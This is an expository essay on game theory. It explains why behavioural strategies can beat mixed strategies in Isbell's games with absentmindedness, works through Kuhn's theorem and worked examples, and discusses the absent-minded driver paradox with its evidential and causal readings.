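# Isbell's 1957 game of repeated forgetting, where behavioural strategies beat mixed strategies

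## Two ways to randomise, and what forgetting does to them

John Isbell's 1957 paper "Finitary Games" allowed for a player who faces the same decision more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. Such a player can do better on average by randomising afresh each time the decision comes up than by choosing a whole plan before the game starts, even if the plan is chosen at random. In games where players can tell such occasions apart, a plan drawn at random in advance can always do at least as well as randomising at each decision.

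### Plays, information sets and strategies

Game theorists use a tree to represent a game that unfolds over time. A player moves at each branching point, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the tips. A path from the first move to a tip is called a play. Chance events, such as a deal of cards, count as moves by an extra player called Nature, which chooses each action with a fixed probability.

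To illustrate the definitions, suppose a guard sets a two-letter password for a gate, choosing A or B in the morning and A or B again in the evening. The game tree has four plays: AA, AB, BA and BB. The guard randomises to make the password hard to guess.

The branches don't show what the guard remembers by evening, so the tree also needs information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A guard who remembers the morning letter has three: the morning, the evening after A, and the evening after B. If the guard has forgotten the letter by evening, the two evening points merge into one set, leaving two in total.

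A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for each of the player's information sets. The guard with a good memory has eight (2 × 2 × 2), for instance "A in the morning, and in the evening the same letter as in the morning". The forgetful guard has only four, because the evening letter cannot depend on a morning letter the guard has forgotten.

There are two natural ways to add chance to this. With a mixed strategy, the player makes a single random draw of one pure strategy before play and follows it to the end. With a behavioural strategy, the player attaches a probability to each action at each information set and draws afresh, independently, at every visit. One can also combine the two and draw a behavioural strategy at random before play. The economists Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* (2018), call this combination a general strategy. (Isbell's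 own name for it was "mixed strategy", and what nearly everyone else calls a mixed strategy was for Isbell a "linear strategy", so a reader of the 1957 paper has some translating to do.)

### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

A player has perfect recall if they always remember what they knew and did earlier in the play. Reinhard Selten gave a version in 1975 that one can check directly on the tree, and Hillas and Kvasov adopt it. For any two points x and y in one of the player's information sets, if the player moved earlier on the way to x, they must also have moved on the way to y, at a point in the same earlier information set, and taken the same action there. The forgetful guard fails this test because A leads to one point in the merged evening set and B to the other.

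In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities, whatever the other players do. At each information set, the mixed strategy puts some total probability on the pure strategies that allow the player to get that far. The behavioural strategy plays each action with a probability equal to the share of that total belonging to the pure strategies that choose it.

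Suppose a guard who remembers uses a mixed strategy that puts probability 1/2 on a plan that produces AA, 1/4 on one that produces BA and 1/4 on one that produces BB. In the matching behavioural strategy, the guard chooses A in the morning with probability 1/2. After A, the guard always chooses A again. After B, the guard chooses each letter with probability 1/2, because only the BA and BB plans are still possible and they have equal weight. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives back 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

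Perfect recall makes the phrase "consistent with the player having got that far" unambiguous. Every point in the information set has the same history of the player's own moves, so the same plans are consistent with reaching each one. This isn't true for the forgetful guard. Suppose the guard's mixed strategy is to play AA with probability 1/2 and BB with probability 1/2. A behavioural strategy consists of just two numbers, the probability p of A in the morning and the probability q of A in the evening. To match the mixed strategy, it must never produce AB, so p(1 − q) = 0, and therefore p = 0 or q = 1. But p = 0 rules out AA and q = 1 rules out BB, so no behavioural strategy can match it.

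Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2026) observe in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks leave this half out, and that nearly all of game theory, pure and applied, assumes perfect recall. One attraction of the assumption is that it lets behavioural strategies replace mixed ones, which take more numbers to describe. A player with ten two-way decisions has 1,024 pure strategies, so a mixed strategy takes 1,023 independent numbers, while a behavioural strategy takes ten.

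Converting behavioural strategies back into mixed ones depends on a condition in Kuhn's definition of a game, that no play may meet the same information set twice. (The condition is easy to overlook; *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2021) includes it in a description of Kuhn's framework.) Under this condition, the player can convert any behavioural strategy by drawing an action for each information set before play, independently and with the strategy's probabilities, and writing down the results as a plan. The player consults each line of the plan at most once, so it makes no difference whether that action was drawn beforehand or on arrival. Hillas and Kvasov regard this result as almost implicit in Kuhn's paper and credit the formal statement and proof to Isbell.

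If a play can pass through the same information set twice, the written plan still has only one line for that set, so the player takes the same action both times. A player who draws afresh may take different actions on the two visits. The conversion then fails, and some behavioural strategies have no mixed equivalent, a possibility that the Cambridge textbook *Game Theory* (2013) also acknowledges.

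Players with perfect recall satisfy Kuhn's condition automatically. If a play met one information set first at x and later at y, then by Selten's test the player must also have visited that set before x, and again before that, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite tree. With forgetful players, though, the condition excludes some games. Imperfect recall is any failure of perfect recall, and the kind in which one play passes through the same information set more than once is now called absentmindedness, a name Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave it in 1997. Isbell, who dropped Kuhn's condition, called games that meet it linear and the wider class nonlinear.

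### Ordinary forgetting, in a game adapted from Kuhn

A linear game can still contain plenty of forgetting, and a player who randomises along the way in such a game does worse than one who picks a complete plan at random before play. Hillas and Kvasov show this with a slightly modified version of a game from Kuhn's 1953 paper. The game is two-player and zero-sum, so whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses.

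- Nature tosses a fair coin.
- On heads, player 1 chooses In or Out. Out ends the play, and player 1 loses 1.
- On tails, player 2 chooses IN or OUT. OUT ends the play, and player 1 gains 1.
- After In or IN, player 1 chooses S or D without knowing which of the two came before. S gains player 1 2 after In and loses 2 after IN. With D it is the other way round.

When player 1 comes to choose between S and D, then, they have forgotten whether they have already moved. That violates perfect recall, since one point in the information set has an earlier move by player 1 behind it and the other has none. But no play meets any information set twice, so the game is linear. Averaging over the coin toss gives player 1's expected payoff from each pure strategy:

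| Player 1's plan | Against IN | Against OUT |
|---|---|---|
| In, S | 0 | 3/2 |
| In, D | 0 | −1/2 |
| Out, S | −3/2 | 0 |
| Out, D | 1/2 | 0 |

For example, (Out, D) against IN loses 1 on heads and gains 2 on tails, which averages to 1/2.

Player 1 does not need (In, D) or (Out, S), because tossing a fair coin between the other two plans earns 1/4 against IN and 3/4 against OUT, which beats both (In, D) and (Out, S) in each column. So let player 1 draw (In, S) with probability w and (Out, D) with probability 1 − w. The expected payoff is (1 − w)/2 against IN and 3w/2 against OUT. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, which happens at w = 1/4, where both are 3/8. Player 1 can guarantee 3/8 on average with the mixed strategy 1/4 (In, S) and 3/4 (Out, D). Player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by choosing IN with probability 3/4.

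What can player 1 guarantee with a behavioural strategy? Let p be the probability of In, s the probability of S, and r the probability with which player 2 chooses IN. Once player 1 is choosing between S and D, the expected payoff is 2s − 2(1 − s) = 4s − 2 if In came before, and 2 − 4s if IN did. The two sides of the coin then give

heads: p(4s − 2) − (1 − p) = p(4s − 1) − 1

tails: r(2 − 4s) + (1 − r) = 1 − r(4s − 1)

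and their average is

(p − r)(4s − 1)/2.

Player 2 can always keep this payoff at or below zero. If s is greater than 1/4, the second factor is positive, and player 2 chooses IN every time. Then r = 1, and the first factor is p − 1, which cannot be positive. If s is less than 1/4, the second factor is negative, and player 2 chooses OUT every time. Then r = 0, and the first factor is p, which cannot be negative. If s is 1/4, the payoff is zero for any p and r. A behavioural strategy can therefore guarantee at most 0, while the mixed strategy guarantees 3/8.

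Player 1 gains nothing by copying the frequencies of the optimal mixed strategy, which chooses In and S a quarter of the time each. With p = s = 1/4 and independent draws, the useless combinations (In, D) and (Out, S) each occur with probability 3/16 and cancel the whole advantage. The mixed strategy works because it always pairs S with In and D with Out. A player who draws plan (Out, D) uses D only after player 2 has chosen IN, which is exactly when D benefits player 1.

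One can picture a separate agent acting at each information set, a device that Kuhn mentions. Under a mixed strategy, the agents receive matching sealed instructions before play, so neither has to learn what the other did. Under a behavioural strategy, each agent flips their own coin, and they cannot confer. A forgetful player using a mixed strategy therefore needs some way to remember the result of the advance draw, even while forgetting the moves it led to.

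With coordination lost, the game also has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, as Hillas and Kvasov show. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Against any given r, player 1 can get 3(1 − r)/2 by playing (In, S) or r/2 by playing (Out, D), and the better of these is always at least 3/8. But player 2 can hold any behavioural strategy of player 1's to a payoff of 0 or less. Player 1's equilibrium payoff would therefore have to be both at least 3/8 and at most 0, which is impossible.

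In a linear game, a mixed strategy can imitate any behavioural strategy, so randomising along the way never gains anything over a mixed strategy, and a forgetful player can do worse by it. A player with no opponent doesn't need to randomise at all in a linear game, because the average payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. Isbell's result, that behavioural strategies can beat mixed ones, therefore needed a kind of forgetting that Kuhn's definition had ruled out.

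Isbell trained in game theory at Princeton, where Albert Tucker supervised the 1954 dissertation "Absolute Games", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *John Rolfe Isbell*. Tucker also edited, with Dresher and Wolfe, *Contributions to the Theory of Games, Volume III*, the 1957 collection in which "Finitary Games" is the third chapter. Isbell later became better known for topology and category theory. Contributors to nLab, a wiki that covers category theory, trace both "Isbell duality" and the term "locale" to Isbell's papers of the 1960s and 1970s.

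## Isbell's game and the theorem behind it

Suppose the guard who sets the two-letter password forgets the morning letter and also cannot tell, on each occasion, whether it is morning or evening. The morning point and both evening points then belong to one information set, so a complete plan contains a single instruction. The guard has two pure strategies, "always A" and "always B", which produce AA and BB. Choosing between them at random never produces AB or BA. But a guard who tosses a fair coin on each occasion produces each of the four passwords with probability 1/4.

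Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* that Kuhn's definition of a game excluded this guard, as did Selten's in 1975. Isbell allowed the guard by dropping the rule that a play may meet each information set only once.

Alpern (1985), in *Games with Repeated Decisions*, later called games of this wider class "repetitive" rather than nonlinear.

### A game with two visits

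The game that textbooks attribute to Isbell has an opponent and involves two kinds of forgetting. A much smaller game isolates the kind that matters. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a general method for constructing such games. The simplest tree it works on has two decision points.

The game has one player, one information set and two actions, Continue and Exit. Exit on the first visit ends the game. Continue leads to a second visit, which the player cannot distinguish from the first, and either action then ends the game. The payoff is 1 for Continue followed by Exit, and 0 otherwise.

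Both pure strategies earn 0. "Always exit" ends the play too early, and "always continue" never exits. A mixed strategy earns an average of these two payoffs, so it also earns 0. With a behavioural strategy that continues with probability p at each visit, the chance of continuing and then exiting is

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²,

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A general strategy does no better, because it averages p(1 − p) over several values of p and none of them gives more than 1/4. A player with a working memory would continue the first time, exit the second time and earn 1 for certain. Coin tosses therefore recover a quarter of what the forgetting costs, and a plan chosen in advance recovers none of it.

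The same idea works for any number of visits. Let the player face the choice up to n times without recognising it, and pay 1 only for an exit on the nth visit. The player must continue n − 1 times and then exit, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). The slope of this expression in p is

pⁿ⁻²[(n − 1) − np],

which is positive below p = (n − 1)/n and negative above it, so the best p is (n − 1)/n. In other words, the player exits with probability 1/n at each visit.

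| Visits | Best chance of continuing | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4/27, about 0.148 |
| 10 | 9/10 | about 0.039 |

For large n, the chance of success with the best p is close to 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. This shrinks towards zero as n grows but stays positive, while every pure strategy earns exactly zero. The choice of p also matters more as n grows. With ten visits, a fair coin succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, roughly forty times less often than the best p.

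### Where the conversion breaks

In a linear game, a player can turn any behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all the draws before play and writing down the results. In the two-visit game the written plan has one line, which says Continue with probability p and Exit with probability 1 − p. Here are the probabilities of the three plays:

| Play | Fresh draw at each visit | One draw before play |
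|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Continue, Exit | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Continue, Continue | p² | p |

The conversion gives the correct probability in the first row. But under the converted strategy, a player who continues once always continues again, so all the winning play's probability moves to the bottom row.

The exact step that fails can be found in the proof of Isbell's conversion theorem in *Mathematical Foundations of Game Theory* (Laraki, Renault and Sorin, 2019). With the other players' moves fixed, the probability of a play under the behavioural strategy is the product of the probabilities of the player's actions along it. Under the mixed strategy, it is the total weight of all plans that prescribe those actions. These plans may prescribe any action at information sets that the play misses, and the probabilities of the actions at each of these sets add up to 1. This leaves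 one factor for each set that the play meets. If the play meets each set only once, the product of these factors is the same as under the behavioural strategy.

The two calculations can differ when a play meets an information set twice. If the player takes the same action both times, its probability is multiplied in twice under the behavioural strategy but only once under the mixed strategy. If the player takes different actions, the behavioural strategy can still give the play a positive probability, but the mixed strategy gives it zero because no plan prescribes both actions.

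### The theorem

Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with proving that, in a one-player game, a behavioural strategy can be strictly better than every pure strategy only if there is absentmindedness. Their own version of the theorem includes a converse:

- If a one-player game has no absentmindedness, then for every behavioural strategy there is a pure strategy that earns at least as much.
- If the game has absentmindedness, one can keep the tree and the information sets and choose new payoffs so that some behavioural strategy earns strictly more than every pure strategy.

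Beating every pure strategy means beating every mixed strategy as well.

For the first half, take any behavioural strategy, pick one information set, and hold the probabilities at all the other sets fixed. The probability of a play is a product of the probabilities of the moves along it. Because no play meets the chosen set more than once, at most one factor in each product comes from there. The expected payoff therefore has the form

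β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + γ,

where β₁, β₂ and so on are the probabilities of the actions at the chosen set, and the γs do not depend on them. (The last γ collects the plays that miss the set.) The βs add up to 1, so the part before the last γ is a weighted average of γ₁, γ₂ and the rest, and it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the player always takes the action with the largest γ, the payoff stays the same or rises. Now move to the next information set and do the same, leaving the first set as it is. Once every set has had its turn, the player has a pure strategy, and at no step has the payoff fallen.

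To illustrate the argument, suppose a guard earns 1 for the password AB and 0 for any other. If the guard has forgotten the morning letter by evening but knows the time of day, choosing A with probability p in the morning and q in the evening gives an expected payoff of p(1 − q). Using a fair coin both times earns 1/4. Always choosing A in the morning raises this to 1/2, and also always choosing B in the evening raises it to 1. If the guard doesn't know the time of day, q must equal p, and the payoff becomes p(1 − p). The weighted-average argument no longer applies, because changing p alters both factors. The payoff peaks at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at the pure strategies, p = 0 and p = 1.

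For the second half, absentmindedness means that some play passes through a point x and later through a point y in the same information set. Let a be the action at x that leads towards y. The same actions are available at y, and Piccione and Rubinstein assume that there are always at least two, so y has an action b that differs from a. Let z be any outcome that can follow b at y, and let the payoff be 1 at z and 0 everywhere else. A pure strategy prescribes the same action at x and y, so it can never reach z and always earns 0. A behavioural strategy that gives every action positive probability reaches z with positive probability, because the definition of the game also gives every chance move positive probability, so its expected payoff is more than 0.

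The converse doesn't say that an absentminded player should always randomise. The payoffs matter, and under many of them a firm plan is best. In another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a player meets one information set twice and then may meet a second one. With a as the probability of choosing L at each visit to the first set and b as the probability of L at the second, the expected payoff is

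a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b).

For any fixed a, this is a weighted average of a² and 3a(1 − a), with weights b and 1 − b. The first is at most 1 and the second at most 3/4, so the player's highest possible payoff is 1, from choosing L every time, and coin tosses only lower it.

The theorem concerns a single player, but a related result covers games with several. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite a 2001 proof by Ritzberger that, in finite games, every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy exactly when there is no absentmindedness, meaning that no play meets an information set twice. They extend one direction of this result to games that may go on forever or offer a continuum of actions, showing that mixed strategies can reproduce whatever behavioural strategies achieve if there is no absentmindedness.

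### An organisation as the player

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell pictured the player as an organisation whose agents all want the same thing and act on different occasions. A strategy is the set of instructions the organisation gives them. This interpretation doesn't require anyone's memory to fail, so it avoids what may seem an odd assumption, that someone forgets having made a decision but still remembers to toss the right coin. Instead, the agents may have trouble communicating, or the organisation may have to keep its instructions too simple to distinguish one occasion from the next.

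*Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a similar image. A player sends two proxies into the game with the same strategies, and a proxy who arrives does not know whether the other has already been there. In the two-visit game, the organisation needs the first proxy to continue and the second to exit. The proxies can't follow the instruction "first proxy continue, second proxy exit", because neither knows which one they are. If the instruction is "continue" or "exit", both obey it and the organisation earns nothing. Tossing a coin at head office to choose between these instructions doesn't help, because both proxies still receive the same one.

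The organisation can, however, tell each proxy to toss a separate coin on arrival. The two coins disagree with probability 1/2, and in half of those cases the first coin comes up "continue", which gives the 1/4. (Here we imagine the second proxy tossing a coin even when the first has already exited, which doesn't affect the payoff.) Because the proxies know and want the same things, only separate coins can make them act differently.

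A common draw helped in the game adapted from Kuhn because the agents needed to match their actions. The two proxies need to take different actions, so a common draw only makes them fail together.

The picture also helps explain what the player may carry. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external devices for keeping track of what the player would otherwise forget. A note on the door reading "someone has been here" would split the information set in two and let the organisation earn 1. This rule allows a coin because it keeps no record of earlier visits.

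Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework does not accept such trees as games. It defines an action as the set of outcomes it leaves open, and two different actions at the same information set may not share an outcome. In the two-visit tree, Exit has to include both "exit at the first visit" and "exit at the second". Continue, taken at the first visit, leaves open "exit at the second" and "continue twice", so both actions include "exit at the second". This is a serious objection if an action has to settle by itself which of the remaining outcomes can still happen. It seems much weaker if the player is an organisation, because one proxy's decision to continue leaves the other free to exit, and an outcome can coherently require one proxy to continue and the other to exit.

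### The game that carries Isbell's name

Separate coins make agents differ and a common draw makes them agree. Some games call for both, and the one that Laraki and colleagues call "Isbell's game" is among them. It has two players, and player 2 tries to keep player 1's payoff down. Laraki and colleagues give the payoff that player 1 can guarantee on average with each type of strategy:

| Player 1 uses | Guaranteed payoff |
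|---|---|
| Pure strategies | 0 |
| Behavioural strategies | 25/64 |
| Mixed strategies | 1/2 |
| General strategies | 9/16 |

The following rules, told as a story about a coin and two drawers, produce all four numbers.

- Player 1 can hide the coin in the left drawer, hide it in the right drawer, or wait.
- After waiting, player 1 faces the same choice again and doesn't know that it is the second time. Hiding the coin now earns 1 at once, and waiting again earns 0.
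- If player 1 hid the coin the first time, they have to write down which drawer it is in, but they have forgotten. A wrong answer earns 0.
- After a right answer, player 2 opens one drawer without knowing where the coin is. Player 1 earns 0 if the coin is there and 1 if it isn't.

With full memory, player 1 would wait once, hide the coin the second time and earn 1. A forgetful player cannot guarantee this payoff with a pure strategy, because choosing "wait" means waiting both times, and if player 1 always uses the same drawer, player 2 may open it.

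With a mixed strategy, player 1 can pick a drawer at random before play, hide the coin there at once, and write down the drawer picked. Player 2 then finds the coin half the time. No mixed strategy can guarantee player 1 more than 1/2, because no pure strategy earns more than 1/2 against an opponent who opens a drawer at random.

Now let player 1 use a behavioural strategy that hides the coin with probability h at each visit. The best choice is to use both drawers equally often and to write down either drawer with probability 1/2. Waiting and then hiding has probability (1 − h)h. Hiding at once has probability h, but then the answer is right only half the time and player 2 looks in the wrong drawer only half the time. Altogether player 1 earns

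h(1 − h) + h/4,

which is largest at h = 5/8, where it is 25/64. The fresh draws make it possible to wait and then hide, which no plan can do. But they also separate the answer from the hiding place, and in this game the second effect costs player 1 more than the first one brings in.

A general strategy avoids that cost. Player 1 draws a drawer before play and always writes down that drawer, but decides afresh at each visit whether to hide the coin there or wait. The answer is now always right, and the payoff becomes

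h(1 − h) + h/2.

The best h is 3/4, which gives a payoff of 9/16. Player 1 cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who opens a drawer at random limits every behavioural strategy, and therefore every general strategy, to at most 9/16. In this game, fresh draws alone do worse than a plan drawn in advance, and they help only when the player combines them with an advance draw.

The best general strategy here picks at random between two behavioural strategies, one for each drawer. Alpern proved that a finite number is always enough. Hillas and Kvasov give a short proof. They describe each behavioural strategy by a list of numbers, one for each outcome, showing how likely the player's own moves are to lead there. A general strategy corresponds to an average of these lists. By a theorem of Carathéodory, any average of lists with T entries is also an average of at most T + 1 of them, so in a game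 with T outcomes the player never needs more than T + 1 behavioural strategies.

The player cannot use one fixed set of behavioural strategies for all purposes, though, as Hillas and Kvasov show with the two-visit tree. If the player exits with probability x at each visit, exiting at the first visit is 1/(1 − x) times as likely as exiting at the second. Suppose the smallest positive x in the set is 0.2. Then in any random draw from the set that can lead to an exit at the second visit, an exit at the first is at least 1.25 times as likely. A player who exits with probability 0.1 has a ratio of about 1.11, which no such draw can reproduce. Adding 0.1 to the set would still leave out the ratios produced by smaller values of x.

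## The absent-minded driver of 1997

Few game theorists studied games of Isbell's kind over the next forty years. Interest revived in 1997, when an issue of *Games and Economic Behavior* carried Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the absent-minded driver and a series of replies.

A driver sits in a bar late at night and plans the trip home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who passes both exits cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one the driver will not remember whether they have already passed another. The driver knows all this when planning the trip.

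### The plan made at the bar

This is the two-visit game with a small reward added for continuing twice. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1, so no mixed strategy earns more than 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin already gives an expected payoff of 5/4. The slope of the expected payoff, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. The driver then takes the first exit with probability 1/3, gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9.

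So far this is Isbell's phenomenon, and Piccione and Rubinstein credit him with the theorem behind it and the picture of the player as an organisation. They also credit Isbell and Kuhn with showing that some games have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and Isbell and Alpern with proving that equilibria in general strategies exist for a class of games with imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein added the driver's story and asked what the driver should choose on reaching an exit.

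### Second thoughts on the highway

The driver knew at the bar that they would reach an exit, and their preferences have not changed since. It seems the plan that was best at the bar should still be best now.

A driver who has no coin and has planned to continue passes both exits on every trip, so on seeing one the driver gives probability 1/2 to each. Turning off earns 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing earns 1, so the driver wants to turn off. But a driver who reasons this way would have turned off at the first exit, so this must be the first exit, and turning off here earns 0. Continuing now looks better, which returns the driver to the original plan, and the reasoning repeats.

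Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the driver makes 900 trips, continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit. They reach the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times on average, so 900 of the 1,500 arrivals, or 3/5, are at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein take this frequency as the driver's belief that they are at the first exit.

Now let the driver reset the probability of continuing, and let the new value p apply both at this exit and at any later one. If this is the first exit, the payoff is 4p − 3p², as it was at the bar. If it is the second, the payoff is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by the driver's belief gives

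(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = (8 + 6p − 9p²)/5.

Keeping to p = 2/3 is worth 8/5, but p = 1/3 is worth 9/5, the most available. The driver drops the plan.

The new plan doesn't last either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so their belief in being at the first rises to 3/4, and the best reset is then 1/2. In general, a driver whose plan is to continue with probability q believes with probability 1/(1 + q) that this is the first exit, and the best reset is

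p = (4 − 3q)/6.

This leaves the plan unchanged only if q = 4/9, so the driver exits with probability 5/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the plan the driver gave up.

The loss comes from counting one effect twice. If the driver raises the chance of continuing slightly above q, the change at the first exit replaces a payoff of 0 with the value of reaching the second exit, 4 − 3q. At the second exit it replaces 4 with 1, but only a fraction q of trips get that far, so the effect per trip is −3q. The two effects sum to 4 − 6q, which is zero at q = 2/3. A driver reviewing the plan on the road counts both effects when imagining being at the first exit, then counts the second effect again when imagining being at the second. This makes the total 4 − 9q, which is zero at q = 4/9.

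### Controlling one exit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that there is no paradox. They hold that a driver at one exit can choose only what to do there, and that any reasoning that applies at one exit must also apply at the other. The driver should therefore treat their behaviour at the other exit as fixed and decide only whether to continue or turn off now.

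Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. The two choices are worth

exit: (3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 8/5

continue: (3/5)(4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) + (2/5)(1) = 8/5.

If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, continuing and exiting are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. For any other probability q, the expected payoff from continuing minus that from exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The driver should therefore certainly continue if q is below 2/3 and certainly exit if q is above 2/3, which differs from what they expect of themselves at the other exit. Only 2/3, the probability planned at the bar, avoids this mismatch.

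The number 8/5 is odd because the driver valued the same plan at 4/3 in the bar. Grove and Halpern, in another of the 1997 papers, pointed out that the driver would refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip at an exit, having thought it a fair offer before setting out. The value rises because averaging over arrivals counts some trips twice, not because the trip has become more valuable. The 900 trips earn 1,200 in total, or 4/3 each, and all of it comes from the 600 trips that pass the first exit. Counting each of those 600 trips twice gives 2,400 over 1,500 arrivals, or 8/5.

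Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same solution in their original paper, under the name "modified multiself approach". They imagine a separate self at each visit who takes the other self's behaviour as given, and prove that such a self never gains by departing from the best plan made in advance. This holds only with the frequency belief. They also consider a belief that gives every trip equal weight and divides that weight among the exits the trip passes. For the driver's plan, this gives 2/3 for the first exit instead of 3/5. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the driver would abandon the plan.

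They had no firm view on which belief is right, but they found that the second can lead the driver to accept a series of bets that loses money on average. Suppose a coin decides whether a trip has one exit (heads) or two (tails), and the driver always continues. With equal weight on each trip, the driver believes at every exit that heads has probability 1/2, and so will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If someone offers this bet at every exit, the driver wins $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, an average loss of 45 cents per trip.

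### Why the authors left the matter open

The modified multiself approach keeps the best plan, but Piccione and Rubinstein objected that it rests on an extra assumption. When deciding at one exit, the driver must treat their behaviour at the other as fixed, even though the same driver decides there with the same information. One could equally assume that the driver will do next time whatever they decide to do this time, which leads to exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein found some appeal in both assumptions but thought neither valid in every case. They did not doubt that a driver who can commit to a plan at the bar should choose the one that earns 4/3.

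In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) wrote of the paradox that they were "still confused about its resolution". They rejected the claim that changing one's behaviour at a later exit would take a mysterious psychic process. They thought it no less mysterious for a driver not to treat a change of mind now as evidence of what they will do later in identical circumstances.

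They also described a case in which the driver does control both exits. At each exit, a computer program calculates the rational probability of continuing and prompts the driver to type Y or N. Typing Y applies that probability, while typing N replaces the program with one that uses a different stated probability of continuing at this exit and any later one. Suppose the probability is 2/3 under the original program and 1/3 under the replacement. A driver who believes they typed Y at any earlier exit values N at 9/5 and Y at 8/5.

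The case removes the objection that nobody could control a later exit, but it does less to support the driver's reasoning. A driver who types N whenever asked will type it at the first exit and so continue with probability 1/3 throughout. That earns 1, well short of 9/5. To earn 9/5, the driver must have typed Y at the first exit and N at the second, which is impossible to arrange for someone who can't tell the exits apart. Aumann and colleagues' second requirement, that the same reasoning apply at both exits, still applies here, although their first requirement fails.

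Their solution also has a limitation, because a plan can pass the one-exit test and still be poor. Suppose the guard who doesn't know the time of day earns 2 for the password AA, 1 for BB and nothing for AB or BA. A guard who always chooses B earns 1, and changing a single letter would reduce that to 0. The plan passes even though always choosing A earns twice as much, so the test can't be relied on to find a good plan.

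Other replies changed the description of the problem. Gilboa treated the driver as two agents, with chance deciding who acts first. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein noted another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The car gets home if the continuing agent acts first, so the average payoff is 2. The original driver cannot earn that much, which suggests that the two-agent game is a different problem.

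Halpern supposed that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit, where the plan from the bar is still best. Piccione and Rubinstein could see why a driver who wants to change the plan might conclude that this is the first exit, since the driver would have changed it at the first opportunity, but not why a driver content with the plan should conclude the same.

All the solutions that recover 2/3 need a random device. Without one, both firm plans fail the one-exit test, because a driver who expects to continue at the other exit prefers to exit now, and a driver who expects to exit there prefers to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this version, and saw no reason why a rational driver must always have a random device.

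### Evidential and causal readings

Philosophers have connected the disagreement to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by the payoff one should expect on learning that one has taken them. A driver who follows causal decision theory treats the choice at the other exit as settled, as Aumann and colleagues do. A driver who follows evidential decision theory expects to choose the same probability at both exits, because the same person is choosing with the same information.

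Each theory also needs a belief about where the driver is, which makes the problem resemble Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a coin and wake Beauty once after heads or twice after tails, erasing her memory of each waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should believe in heads with probability 1/3, because only a third of wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake whichever way the coin landed. For the driver, counting arrivals gives the thirder's 3/5, and dividing each trip's weight among its exits gives the halfer's 2/3.

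*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two combinations of a decision theory with a way of assigning probabilities that always preserve the best plan made in advance. One joins causal theory to thirding, and for the driver this is the 8/5 calculation. The other joins evidential theory to a form of halving. Every trip reaches an exit, so arriving at one doesn't change the halfer's probabilities for the three outcomes. The evidential driver therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and chooses 2/3.

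If the beliefs are swapped, both drivers depart from the plan made at the bar. An evidential thirder averages over arrivals, which makes a plan worth 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p). This is largest when p is about 0.53, and that plan earns only about 1.28 per trip. A causal halfer would continue for certain, which is worth 5/3 at the exit, against 14/9 for keeping to the plan. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, compares all four combinations and finds that the analysis depends on both the belief and the decision theory. So it seems a mistake to ask which belief is correct without also asking what the driver will use it for.

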